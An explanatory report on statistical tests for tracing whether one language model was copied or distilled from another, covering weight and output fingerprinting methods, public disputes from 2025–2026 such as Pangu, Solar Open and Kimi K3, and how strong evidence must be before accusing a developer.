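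The z-score shows that Harbour agrees with Calder-1 more often than with the closest control on prompts of this kind in general, not just on the 1,000 the tester chose. It does not mean there is a 3 in 100 million chance that Harbour wasn't copied from Calder-1, because that probability also depends on how plausible copying was before the test. It also doesn't show why the two models agree. They might share weights or training data, or Harbour's makers might have distilled Calder-1.

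The result also depends heavily on the controls. Suppose the tester adds another unrelated model that was trained on much the same public data as Calder-1 and agrees with Harbour on 610 prompts. The gap shrinks to ten prompts, z falls to about 0.46, and the test no longer indicates descent, even though Harbour and Calder-1 are unchanged. The calculation is also approximate, because it treats the two counts as independent samples although they come from the same prompts.

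Using more prompts does not fix this. With 10,000 prompts, a gap of two points (52% against 50%) gives a z-score of about 2.8, which is statistically significant against one control. But unrelated models often differ by that much, since some have more similar training data than others. A larger sample makes the tester more certain that the gap exists, but not that descent explains it.

Nikolić and colleagues saw the same effect. They used one benchmark of popular models with 1 to 4 billion weights and a more varied one of smaller models. On the varied benchmark, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall (the share of real descendants that the test found) from 56% to 77%, while precision (the share of reported matches that were correct) fell from 95% to 92%. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90% across the two benchmarks. When the tester already suspected a particular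 parent, precision was close to 100%.

With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the benchmark of popular models and below 10% on the varied one. The varied benchmark included specialised models, such as those for medicine or programming, and two medical models may often agree because both are medical. A tester who suspects that a coding model is a copy should therefore use other coding models as controls.

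These figures come from models whose makers had no reason to expect a test. The models have at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than the frontier models that governments want to control.

### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. They therefore look for something that an unrelated model could not share except by chance. Developers usually shuffle their training data at random, so that the order of the documents is unique to one training run. Models also remember later documents slightly better than earlier ones. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing shows through the new.)

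If Harbour derives from Calder-1, it should find the documents from late in Calder-1's training a little more probable than the early ones. If Harbour is unrelated, it may have trained on all the same documents, but it can't know Calder's random order, and there should be no pattern. The tester ranks the documents by how probable Harbour finds them, ranks them again by their place in Calder's training, and computes the correlation ρ between the rankings. For n documents the test statistic is

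t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

The correlations in the experiments were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.01 and 10,000 documents, the t-statistic is about 1, which could easily arise by chance. With a million documents it is about 10, and the probability of getting such a value by chance is far below one in a billion. Some documents are easier than others for any model to predict, and this variation obscures the correlation. Subtracting an independent model's scores removes much of this noise and reduces the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

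Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is public. All but six had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower. The tests used about 100,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo. Three of the four weakest Pythia results came from models whose quality had fallen badly during fine-tuning.

The method also produced a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, suggesting that one Pythia model, which researchers often use to study training, was trained on a different version of the data from the one its documentation stated.

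The test works best if the tester can see the probabilities the suspect assigns to words, but Kuditipudi and colleagues also got low p-values by estimating those probabilities from the suspect's replies. The test is much weaker if the tester has only some text the suspect wrote. One method, which looks for phrases from the training data, needed several hundred thousand tokens before it gave consistently low p-values, even for an unmodified model. Another method, which retrains copies of the reference on reshuffled data, gave a median p-value of about 0.001 from 640 tokens, but those p-values are approximate and the signal weakened after modest fine-tuning. Neither method could reliably trace a few short social media posts to a modified model.

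For an accusation, this test has two advantages over comparing outputs with controls. Like the independence test, it has an exact false positive rate. It also gives some evidence of which model came from which, because if Calder had built Calder-1 from Harbour, Harbour would carry no trace of the training order Calder used afterwards. The test doesn't fully rule out distillation, since a student model that learned from Calder-1's answers would also depend on Calder-1's training. The experiments covered fine-tuned and merged models but not distilled ones.

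The main practical obstacle is that Calder must have kept a record of the training order and be willing to use it. Developers rarely reveal their training data, for commercial and copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A court or foreign government would also have to trust that Calder had not made up the order after seeing Harbour's answers.

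### Fingerprints from a few tokens

Three studies from 2026 use much less information. They use a model's short answers to place it among many others, rather than testing one accusation in depth.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open models 250 fixed prompts, such as the start of a sentence about a capital city. For each prompt, they listed each model's 20 most likely next tokens and measured the overlap between two models' lists as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens therefore score 10/30, or 0.33. Their main version takes the lists from a late stage inside the model, which requires the weights, but lists from the final outputs worked better. Using outputs alone, a pair of models from the same lineage group scored higher than a pair from different groups about 90% of the time, and 87% with only the top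 five tokens.

This isn't a test of descent, because models that had trained on identical data but shared no weights scored higher on average (0.48) than fine-tuned models did against their parents (0.39). Models with no documented relationship averaged 0.22. The pattern held for models from three organisations that had all trained on the same public collection of text. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of copying if Calder-1 and Harbour had trained on mostly the same public data.

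Wu and colleagues also tried to find the parents of five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by distillation. DeepSeek had trained existing Qwen and Llama models on the answers of its own model R1. The true parent ranked first in one case and second in the other four, behind a close relative. That would help in deciding which models to examine next, but would not be enough to name the parent in an accusation.

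These five models also show that the word "distilled" can mislead. Their weights come from Qwen or Llama, not R1, so a weight test should link them to those parents and would be correct to find no relation to R1. A rule against derivatives of R1's weights would not cover them.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100 or a favourite colour. He used ten such questions in four languages and repeated each up to 30 times. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time it was asked for a number, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Bruckner measured the distance between sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was typically 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between answers from different models.

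Bruckner mainly wanted to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. His method wrongly rejected 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. When he used it to guess a model's family from its nearest neighbour, it was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

Two of his results are reasons for caution about inferring descent. The AI company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own work and has not said which model, if any, it built on. Palmyra X5's answers were at a distance of 0.141 from those of Qwen3 235B, an open model from Alibaba. Two halves of one model's answers are about that far apart. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used different questions, such as asking models to name a smell or a poet, and found that Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B were each other's nearest neighbours among 94 models.

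Two separate studies agree, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a fluke. But both measured how the models answer, which Parikh says does not prove that one derives from the other. Writer's service also bills 243 input tokens for a one-line question that is 12 tokens with GPT-4o, so it appears to add hidden text to each question, which may affect the answers. Comparing the weights could settle whether Palmyra derives from Qwen3, but outsiders would need access to Palmyra's weights. Even if it does, that would not by itself be wrongdoing, because Qwen3's weights are public.

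The opposite error is also possible. NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 49B is a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found it closer to Qwen models (0.303) than to any Llama model. He concludes that heavy later training had overwritten the signs of its family. A tester who relied on these answers would have named the wrong parent. The weights might still show the connection, since the independence test recognised both heavily retrained and pruned Llama models.

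Parikh's method identifies exact models more accurately than Bruckner's. From 40 one-word answers, it picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. But it can only identify models whose answers it already has. If Calder-1 had never been public, Calder would have to add it to the set of candidates first, or the method would name whichever public model answered most like Harbour. System prompts, the hidden instructions that many chatbots receive, lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

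The earlier part of a conversation can have a similar effect. Tian (2026) found in *Contagious Fingerprints* that when a model continues a conversation another model began, its style moves toward the other model's. Even a model continuing its own long conversation can stop matching its fingerprint. Tests that used reference answers from fresh conversations wrongly flagged Gemma, an open Google model, as a substitute in every long session. When Tian instead had the reference model answer at the same point in the same conversation, the false positive rate was 5.6%.

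Calder could do this too, since it can run Calder-1 on any conversation it has with Harbour. But Tian's method tests whether a reply comes from exactly the claimed model. Fine-tuning would make Harbour's replies different from Calder-1's, so a failed match would not rule out that Harbour is derived from Calder-1.

| Test | Access to the suspect model | Question answered | Reported accuracy | Main weakness |
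|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence test, *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Weights, same design as the reference | Did the two models start from independent random weights? | Negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs; exact false positive rate | Fails if the hidden units are out of order; doesn't show direction |
| Variant for unknown training, from the same paper | Weights | Same question, for whole models or parts of them | Near zero for all related pairs, evenly spread for 141 unrelated ones | No proven error rate; doesn't show direction |
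| Centered residual signatures, Thakur and Khoury | Weights, same depth and width as the reference | Do the models share an ancestor? | Perfect separation on benchmarks of 52 and 45 pairs and on ten public models | Needs many unrelated models of the same design to set a threshold |
| Provenance test, Nikolić and colleagues | Next tokens | Does the suspect agree with the reference more than with any control? | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | Depends on the choice of controls |
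| Palimpsestic test, Kuditipudi and colleagues | Word probabilities, or replies from which to estimate them | Does the suspect carry traces of the reference's training order? | p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 derivatives | Needs the training order and many tokens |
| TokenPrint, Wu and colleagues | Most likely next tokens | Which known models does the suspect most resemble? | True parent in the top two for five of five, first for one | Shared training data can score as high as shared weights |
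| One Token Is Enough, Bruckner | One-word answers | Is this the model that the service advertises? | 7.3% error in both directions; right family 59.5% of the time | Heavy further training can hide the family |
| Forty Questions, Parikh | One-word answers | Which of 94 known models is this? | 92.5% with 40 answers | Always names a model on its list, even if the true one is missing |

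## What happened when accusations of copying were tested in public?

In five public disputes between July 2025 and July 2026, outsiders accused a company of hiding where its model came from. Three ended quickly, each after the accused company itself supplied the decisive evidence. The other two remain open. None involved stolen weights. In four, anyone could download the alleged parent model, and in the fifth, the company was accused of collecting another model's answers.

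### Pangu and Qwen, July 2025

A group that called itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B while presenting it as Huawei's own. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) set out the evidence. The paper listed six names and a shared email address but no institution. Both companies had published their models' weights, so the accusers had white-box access.

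They did not compare the weights one by one. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many parallel sub-networks. Qwen2.5-14B has no such sub-networks, so parts of the two models have different shapes. Yoon and colleagues looked instead at the four tables of weights, Q, K, V and O, in the attention part of each layer, which relates the words of a text to one another. For each table they computed the standard deviation, a measure of how widely its numbers spread. A model with L layers then has four lists of L numbers:

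σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L

The researchers rescaled each list to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computed the correlation between matching lists from two models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. Among the twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also checked documented derivatives, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made by converting an ordinary model, as they suspected Huawei had done. The derivatives' lists stayed close to those of their parent models.

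This statistic's weakness is that it reduces a table of millions of weights to one number, and two tables can have the same spread without sharing anything else. If the spread rose from the first layer to the last in both models, the two lists would correlate strongly even if the models were unrelated. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so a similar training recipe might account for part of a high score. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated pairs reach 0.93, and the study gives no false positive rate.

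Pangu's tokenizer fitted the accusation less well because it differs from Qwen's. To explain the difference, Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had given the mismatched tokens random starting values. They also wrote that the model's main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", but comparing weights cannot establish what the contributors knew.

Huawei denied the accusation. No court, regulator or neutral laboratory is known to have ruled on it, and Alibaba's weights were public, so even proof that Huawei's model came from Alibaba's would have made this a dispute about credit and honesty. A test that matches individual hidden units between the two models could have given better evidence, because it looks for a shared starting point, which a common training recipe can't produce. Anyone could have run such a test on the published files, but nobody was responsible for choosing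 the test or declaring a result, so Huawei could deny the charge and do nothing more.

### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air, January 2026

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a contest to develop national AI models. In August 2025 it chose five teams, which get access to government-funded chips and are eliminated in regular rounds. Each team must train its model from random weights, not fine-tune a foreign one, and must be able to document all of the training.

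On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed on LinkedIn that one of the five entries, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he compared the two models' layer-normalization weights and found a similarity of 96.8% in some sections.

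That sounds like a lot, but layer normalization is a poor place to look for a fingerprint. Its weights are scales that keep the numbers passing through a model in a steady range. Developers normally start every scale at 1, so these weights carry none of the random starting values that separate one training run from another. After training, most of them are still positive, and any two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction. For two unrelated lists with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine similarity is about

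μ² / (μ² + σ²)

If the scales average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.18, the formula gives 0.97, so two unrelated models could produce Ko's figure. A Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's mean first, so unrelated lists score about zero. Upstage ran that calculation and found no overlapping pattern, according to KoreaTechDesk, a site that covers Korean start-ups.

Upstage held a public session in Seoul the day after Ko's post and streamed it on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, compared Ko's method to accusing one English dictionary of copying another because both use the same alphabet. He then presented training logs, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and curves of the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model with random weights assigns roughly equal probability to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary,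 so its loss starts near ln V, which is about 11.9 for 150,000 tokens. A model fine-tuned from a finished one starts much lower, typically around 2. Upstage's curves started high and fell gradually over three months, while the model's scores on a standard exam rose.

Kim also reported that only 0.0004% of Solar Open's parameters matched GLM-4.5-Air's. This is weaker evidence than it seems unless his definition of a match allowed for small differences, because fine-tuning shifts almost every weight slightly. The checkpoints are much better evidence because, although a company could invent a loss curve, anyone who holds the checkpoints can run them, see whether they perform as logged, and check that each one leads to the next. The government had also supplied the chips, so it could compare the logs with its own records of chip use.

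Ko apologised on 3 January and said that he had gone public before cross-checking his analysis. The ministry still made its own assessment of the accusation. A panel of ten outside specialists reviewed every team's technical report and training logs, and Upstage advanced to the next round on 15 January. The panel criticised how Upstage had credited its references but treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not a technical failure.

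The false accusation against Upstage lasted three days. Upstage could end it because it had kept its records and had a strong incentive to show them, as it might have lost a place in the contest if it had refused. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, said that cosine similarity alone can't establish plagiarism and asked for checks based on variance and on whole distributions. But the Pangu accusers had used a variance-based statistic, and their result was also inconclusive because they had too few control models.

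### Naver's vision encoder, January 2026

Within days, developers were circulating an analysis of another entry in the contest, a HyperCLOVA X model from Naver Cloud. It compared the weights of the model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers for the language model to use, with those of the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen. Lee's *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%.

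This score is less than three points above the one that misled Ko, but it is much stronger evidence. The explanation that cleared Upstage cannot account for the Pearson figure, which already subtracts the mean. An encoder's weights also start from random values and mostly scatter around zero, so two encoders trained separately should score near zero on both measures.

Naver admitted that the encoder came from Qwen. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve, said that it had developed the model's "brain" entirely in-house, and defended using the encoder as efficient engineering. The admission settled where the encoder came from but not whether Naver had broken the rule.

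On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver for failing the originality requirement, although its model had passed the performance tests. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said at the ministry's briefing, transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), that Naver had disclosed in its own technical report that it used an open model's weights for its video and audio encoders. He accepted that external encoders are common in development, but objected that Naver had frozen the weights and used them as they were.

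The similarity score would not have established that the encoder was frozen. A frozen copy should match its source at 100%, apart from rounding, so 99.51% might mean that the analysts used a slightly different release of Qwen, or that Naver had retrained the encoder a little. Lee reports that Naver described it as fine-tuned. Ryu relied on the technical report, which was public before anyone had measured the similarity.

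Ryu's remarks also left the rule unclear. His point about frozen weights suggests that a team might pass by updating a borrowed encoder. But The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* quotes him as saying that Naver should have tried "to completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with its own data. A fine-tuned encoder would fail that standard. Ryu promised more specific criteria, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself. When only one component of a model is borrowed, anyone who writes a rule about derivatives will also have to decide whether fine-tuning that component is enough or whether it must be retrained from scratch.

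Eliminated teams had ten days to object, but Naver accepted the decision and did not try to rejoin. It had told the ministry after the controversy began that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the evaluation had already finished and the ministry did not consider this. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that the ministry should care less about training from scratch and more about whether a team has the right to modify and run its model independently. Naver might have met that standard, since the borrowed encoders came with a permissive licence.

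Only the two disputes in the South Korean contest led a government to rule on where a model's weights came from, and Naver's was about as easy as such cases get. The contest's rule concerned the origin of the weights, Naver had disclosed that origin in writing, and the ministry could enforce its decision by withdrawing its own support. An export-control agency would also have to prove that a transfer took place, probably without any written disclosure from the company.

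### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, March 2026

Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 and promoted it as offering frontier-level intelligence. A user of X claimed that it was Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with some additional reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). Outsiders could use Composer 2 only through Cursor's product and could not read its weights, but the user's evidence was a leaked model name that pointed to Kimi.

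Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson confirmed the accusation, as quoted in Briefly's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*: "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!" He added that only about a quarter of the computing used for the model went into the base. Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership. That ended the dispute, apart from criticism that Cursor should have credited Kimi at launch.

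Robinson's figure implies that Cursor used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base model. The European guidelines generally give a modifier a developer's duties when it uses more than a third of the original model's computing, and Composer 2 used about nine times that threshold. A model can therefore count as a clear derivative under a rule about weights and as a new model under a rule about responsibility.

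If Cursor had denied the claim, testers would have had a hard time confirming it. They would have had only the outputs of a model that had gone through heavy further training, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super shows how such training can hide a model's family from an output test. The leaked name was easy to find and required no statistics. But this kind of evidence works only against a developer who is careless or has little to hide, since anyone passing off a stolen model would presumably change its name.

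### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, July 2026

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone could download. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". According to Asia Times, he added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

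The accuser this time was a government, and it had access to K3. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published an evaluation of K3's cyber capabilities that same week. But comparing weights would have done little to test a charge of distillation. Kratsios published no measurements, and *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that he gave no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3.

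Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to describing a test when he told Fox Business that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. In AI research, a watermark is a pattern that a developer hides in a model's text, for example by making it favour a secret set of words. A model trained on enough of that text can pick up a faint trace of the pattern. Finding such a trace would be good evidence that Chinese developers had trained on American outputs, but it would not show how they got them, because text from American models is all over the public web. Bessent may have been using the word loosely, to mean telltale phrases or a model that gives the wrong name for itself. As quoted, he did not name the models or the method.

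Researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time to train K3 on Fable 5's answers. The June directive had kept Fable 5 offline from 12 June until the start of July, so ordinary customers could use it for only about two of the five weeks before K3 came out. Pre-training a model of K3's size takes far longer than that, so Fable's answers could have affected only the later stages of its training. The short window doesn't clear Moonshot, however, because a company that already has the accounts and software can change its target quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during an earlier distillation campaign, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

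The day before Kratsios's post, Moonshot's business head, Huang Zhenxin, had denied that K3 was distilled and credited three technical innovations. Two concern how the model handles long texts and passes information between layers, and a company could use both and still train on another model's answers. Asia Times describes the third, Moon Clip, as a filter that admits only Moonshot's own data. Moonshot could use it to answer the accusation if outsiders could inspect the filter and the data.

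China's commerce ministry said that the American threats of sanctions "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET. The ministry also cited the short interval between the American and Chinese releases in the companies' favour. Its complaint about double standards has some basis, since the American company Thinking Machines Lab said that month that it had used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the Trump administration considers ordinary distillation legitimate but covert distillation on an industrial scale theft. Under that distinction, the offence depends on how a company collected the answers, which testing K3 could not reveal.

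*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers again pointed to the missing evidence. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, whose company had previously complained about Chinese distillation, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT. The government may have had good reasons to keep its evidence secret, but as a result people judged the accusation mostly by how much they trusted the government.

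### Evidence from account logs

Anthropic had published more detailed evidence of distillation five months earlier. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges and might have looked like an ordinary busy customer, so Anthropic looked for accounts that behaved alike. Hundreds of accounts together sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, aimed at the same narrow skills. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and kept to the same timing. Anthropic connected the accounts to companies using internet addresses, request metadata and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says it traced some DeepSeek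 accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

A lineage finding can't provide any of this, and the logs exist whether or not the student model ever becomes public. But the logs are evidence only that a company collected answers, not that it trained on them. The MiniMax case comes closest to showing training, because Anthropic caught the campaign before the resulting model came out and could compare the campaign's timing with the company's published plans. Attribution is harder when requests come through a reseller. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic published a summary rather than the logs, so readers had to rely on a company that was both the alleged victim and a competitor. None of the three accused companies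 had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

In a June 2026 letter to two US senators, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, records one illicit distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models. This case is consistent with the White House claim that somebody was distilling Fable, but a record of questions can't show whether the answers were used to train K3.

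In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA added detail in a joint advisory that names Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists the American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. CyberScoop quotes the advisory's claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The advisory puts the amount distilled at billions of tokens. For comparison, Huawei reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and ten billion would be less than a thousandth of that. The claim that distillation is the core therefore depends on the distilled tokens being unusually useful. They may be, since the later stages of training use much less data but strongly affect a model's skills.

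No sanctions on Moonshot over K3 appear to have followed. In July, Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table", as would the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, reported that talks about listing Moonshot were preliminary, while Commerce was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to chips. In late November The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) described Chinese developers as under pressure from a new licensing rule for chips in overseas data centres and from the American companies' own defences against distillation.

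The lack of sanctions doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence was weak, since a government may decide not to act on a strong finding. The United States added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and June 2026, its longest pause in more than a decade, and a former Commerce official told Malay Mail (2026) that trade policy was overshadowing the list.

### What settled the disputes

| Suspect and alleged source | Published evidence | Response of the accused | Position in December 2026 |
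|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE, Qwen2.5-14B | Correlation of 0.927 between layer statistics | Denial | Open, with no ruling |
| Solar Open, GLM-4.5-Air | 96.8% similarity of layer-normalization weights | Logs and checkpoints | Accuser apologised, ministry cleared Upstage |
| HyperCLOVA X encoder, Qwen encoder | 99.51% similarity of encoder weights | Admission | Ministry eliminated Naver, which accepted |
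| Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 | Leaked model name | Admission | Closed, Moonshot confirmed a partnership |
| Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 | None for K3 itself | Denial | Open, no known sanctions |

The three similarity figures each measure something different, although they look like points on one scale. The 96.8% figure was a false alarm, the 99.51% figure correctly indicated copying, and nobody has established whether the 0.927 means anything. A newspaper reader or a minister could not have told these cases apart from the numbers alone.

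No statistic settled any of the disputes by itself. Naver and Cursor admitted the connection, and Upstage cleared itself with records that only it had. All three had reasons to cooperate. Upstage and Naver wanted to stay in a contest whose organiser could demand answers, and Cursor had a commercial agreement that made it harmless to admit the connection. Huawei and Moonshot, by contrast, faced accusers who could not compel them to produce anything.

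A company that had built a product on stolen weights would be in a position more like Huawei's or Moonshot's. Harbour's makers would gain nothing by admitting that their model came from Calder-1, and a foreign government might well protect them. Outsiders would also find the accusation harder to check than the one against Huawei, because they could not repeat the comparison without Calder-1's secret weights.

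Upstage's defence would carry over best to enforcement. Logs and checkpoints cost little to keep compared with training, and they allowed an innocent company to answer within a day. An authority could ask for them before it accuses anyone. A refusal wouldn't prove guilt, since the records may reveal trade secrets, but the request would quickly clear many developers whom a test had wrongly flagged.

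## How strong must the evidence be to accuse someone?

A positive lineage test is not always enough to justify an accusation. A small p-value means that such a score would be rare among unrelated models, but whether the accused developer is probably guilty also depends on what share of the suspect models are copies.

Suppose a regulator compares 10,000 models with Calder-1, and 100 of them derive from it. If the test catches 95% of derivatives and has a 1% false positive rate, it correctly flags 95 models and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 unrelated ones. A flagged model is therefore only about 49% likely to be a derivative. With a 0.1% false positive rate, there would be about 10 false alarms, and a flagged model would be about 91% likely to be a derivative. Catching all 100 derivatives while keeping the 1% false positive rate would raise the likelihood only from 49% to 50%.

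Forensic statisticians do the same calculation with odds. They divide the probability of the result if the accusation is true by its probability if the accusation is false, and call this the likelihood ratio:

LR = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95

They then multiply the odds before the test by the ratio to get the odds after it:

(1/99) × 95 = 95/99, or about 49%

The likelihood ratio measures only how much evidence the test adds, so the probability that an accusation is true also depends on what investigators believed beforehand. If a tip had already put the probability that Harbour was a copy at 50%, the same result would raise it to 99%. If only one suspect in 10,000 were a copy, it would leave the probability below 1%, so screening a whole model hub requires a much lower false positive rate.

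### How well anyone knows the error rate

In one of the larger measurements, *Witness Overlap* (2026) ran the output test of Nikolić and colleagues on 176 language models, which gave 160 related and 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test caught 146 of the related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair, so 99.3% of its matches were correct. But one pair in 16 was related, which is probably a far higher share than an investigator would find among real suspects. If one pair in 1,000 were related, only about 69% of the matches would be correct.

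Even that figure is based on a single false alarm. With one error in 2,400, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to about 0.23%, and at that rate only 28% of the matches would be correct. The 2,400 pairs also reuse the same 176 models, so they provide less information than 2,400 separate models would.

A test that makes no mistakes on n unrelated pairs could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3/n. Thakur and Khoury separated all 24 unrelated language-model pairs from the related ones. By this rule, their result shows only that the false positive rate is below about 12%, although the wide gap in scores suggests that it is much lower. To demonstrate a rate below 0.1% by counting alone, a laboratory would need to test about 3,000 unrelated pairs without a mistake. The independence test doesn't need such a count because its false positive rate is exact.

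### How a sound test can still mislead

A test for shared ancestry will correctly report a match even if Calder and Harbour's makers separately built on the same public model, or if Harbour lawfully derives from a smaller sibling of Calder-1 that Calder published.

Benchmarks tend to leave these cases out. Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on 107 "hard negatives", which pair models from different families. They excluded wrong parents from the same family, such as version 0.3 of Mistral for Zephyr, which was built from version 0.1, because those models do share lineage. This is reasonable for a test of shared ancestry. But if version 0.3 were controlled and version 0.1 were public, an agency that acted on a match between Zephyr and version 0.3 would accuse an innocent developer.

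If investigators know the public ancestor A, they can subtract its weights from both models and compare what remains:

W(Calder-1) − W(A) and W(Harbour) − W(A)

These differences show what each developer's own training changed. If Harbour was made from Calder-1, the two sets of differences should still resemble each other, but if the developers worked separately, most of the resemblance should disappear. The method works only with the right ancestor, which Calder knows but may not want to disclose.

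For output tests, shared training data and badly chosen control models are the larger risks, as experiments by Nikolić and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues showed. Wu and colleagues took a precaution that accusers could copy by giving each model only one role, so no model used to set the scale for a high score was also a test case. They also grouped models by documented descent rather than by developer, because one company may release models with different parents.

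An accuser can also produce a false match by choosing the test or the threshold after seeing the results. If he tries 20 independent statistics, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance that at least one of them wrongly shows a match is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A large model has dozens of layers with several tables of weights in each, so an accuser can make hundreds of comparisons. The 96.8% similarity in the Solar Open accusation came from only some sections of the models. Readers can't judge such a figure without knowing how many other sections the accuser looked at.

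### False claims within model families

Sometimes the accuser is dishonest. Thakur and Khoury warn that people could misuse their method to make unfounded infringement claims. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, published in January 2026 by Zhuoyi Shang and colleagues, tested a particularly difficult kind of false claim, in which an attacker passes off a close relative of somebody else's model, such as its grandparent, as the parent. The examiner has to accept real parents and reject the other relatives.

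Shang and colleagues begin by building an artificial model from the weights of the claimed parent (θ_P), the child (θ_C) and the parent before training (θ₀):

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

This "evolution model" represents what fine-tuning changed. The examiner gives all three models the same inputs and converts their responses into vectors. A small network, trained on pairs whose relationship is known, combines the child's vector with the evolution model's. If the claim is true, what the child kept and what it lost should together resemble the parent. The score is therefore the cosine similarity between the combined vector and the parent's.

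In families of small image classifiers, scores clustered around 0.83–0.88 for true parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents and 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents. Most unrelated models scored below 0.20. A threshold of 0.3 therefore separates relatives from most unrelated models, and a threshold of 0.7 separates parents from more distant ancestors.

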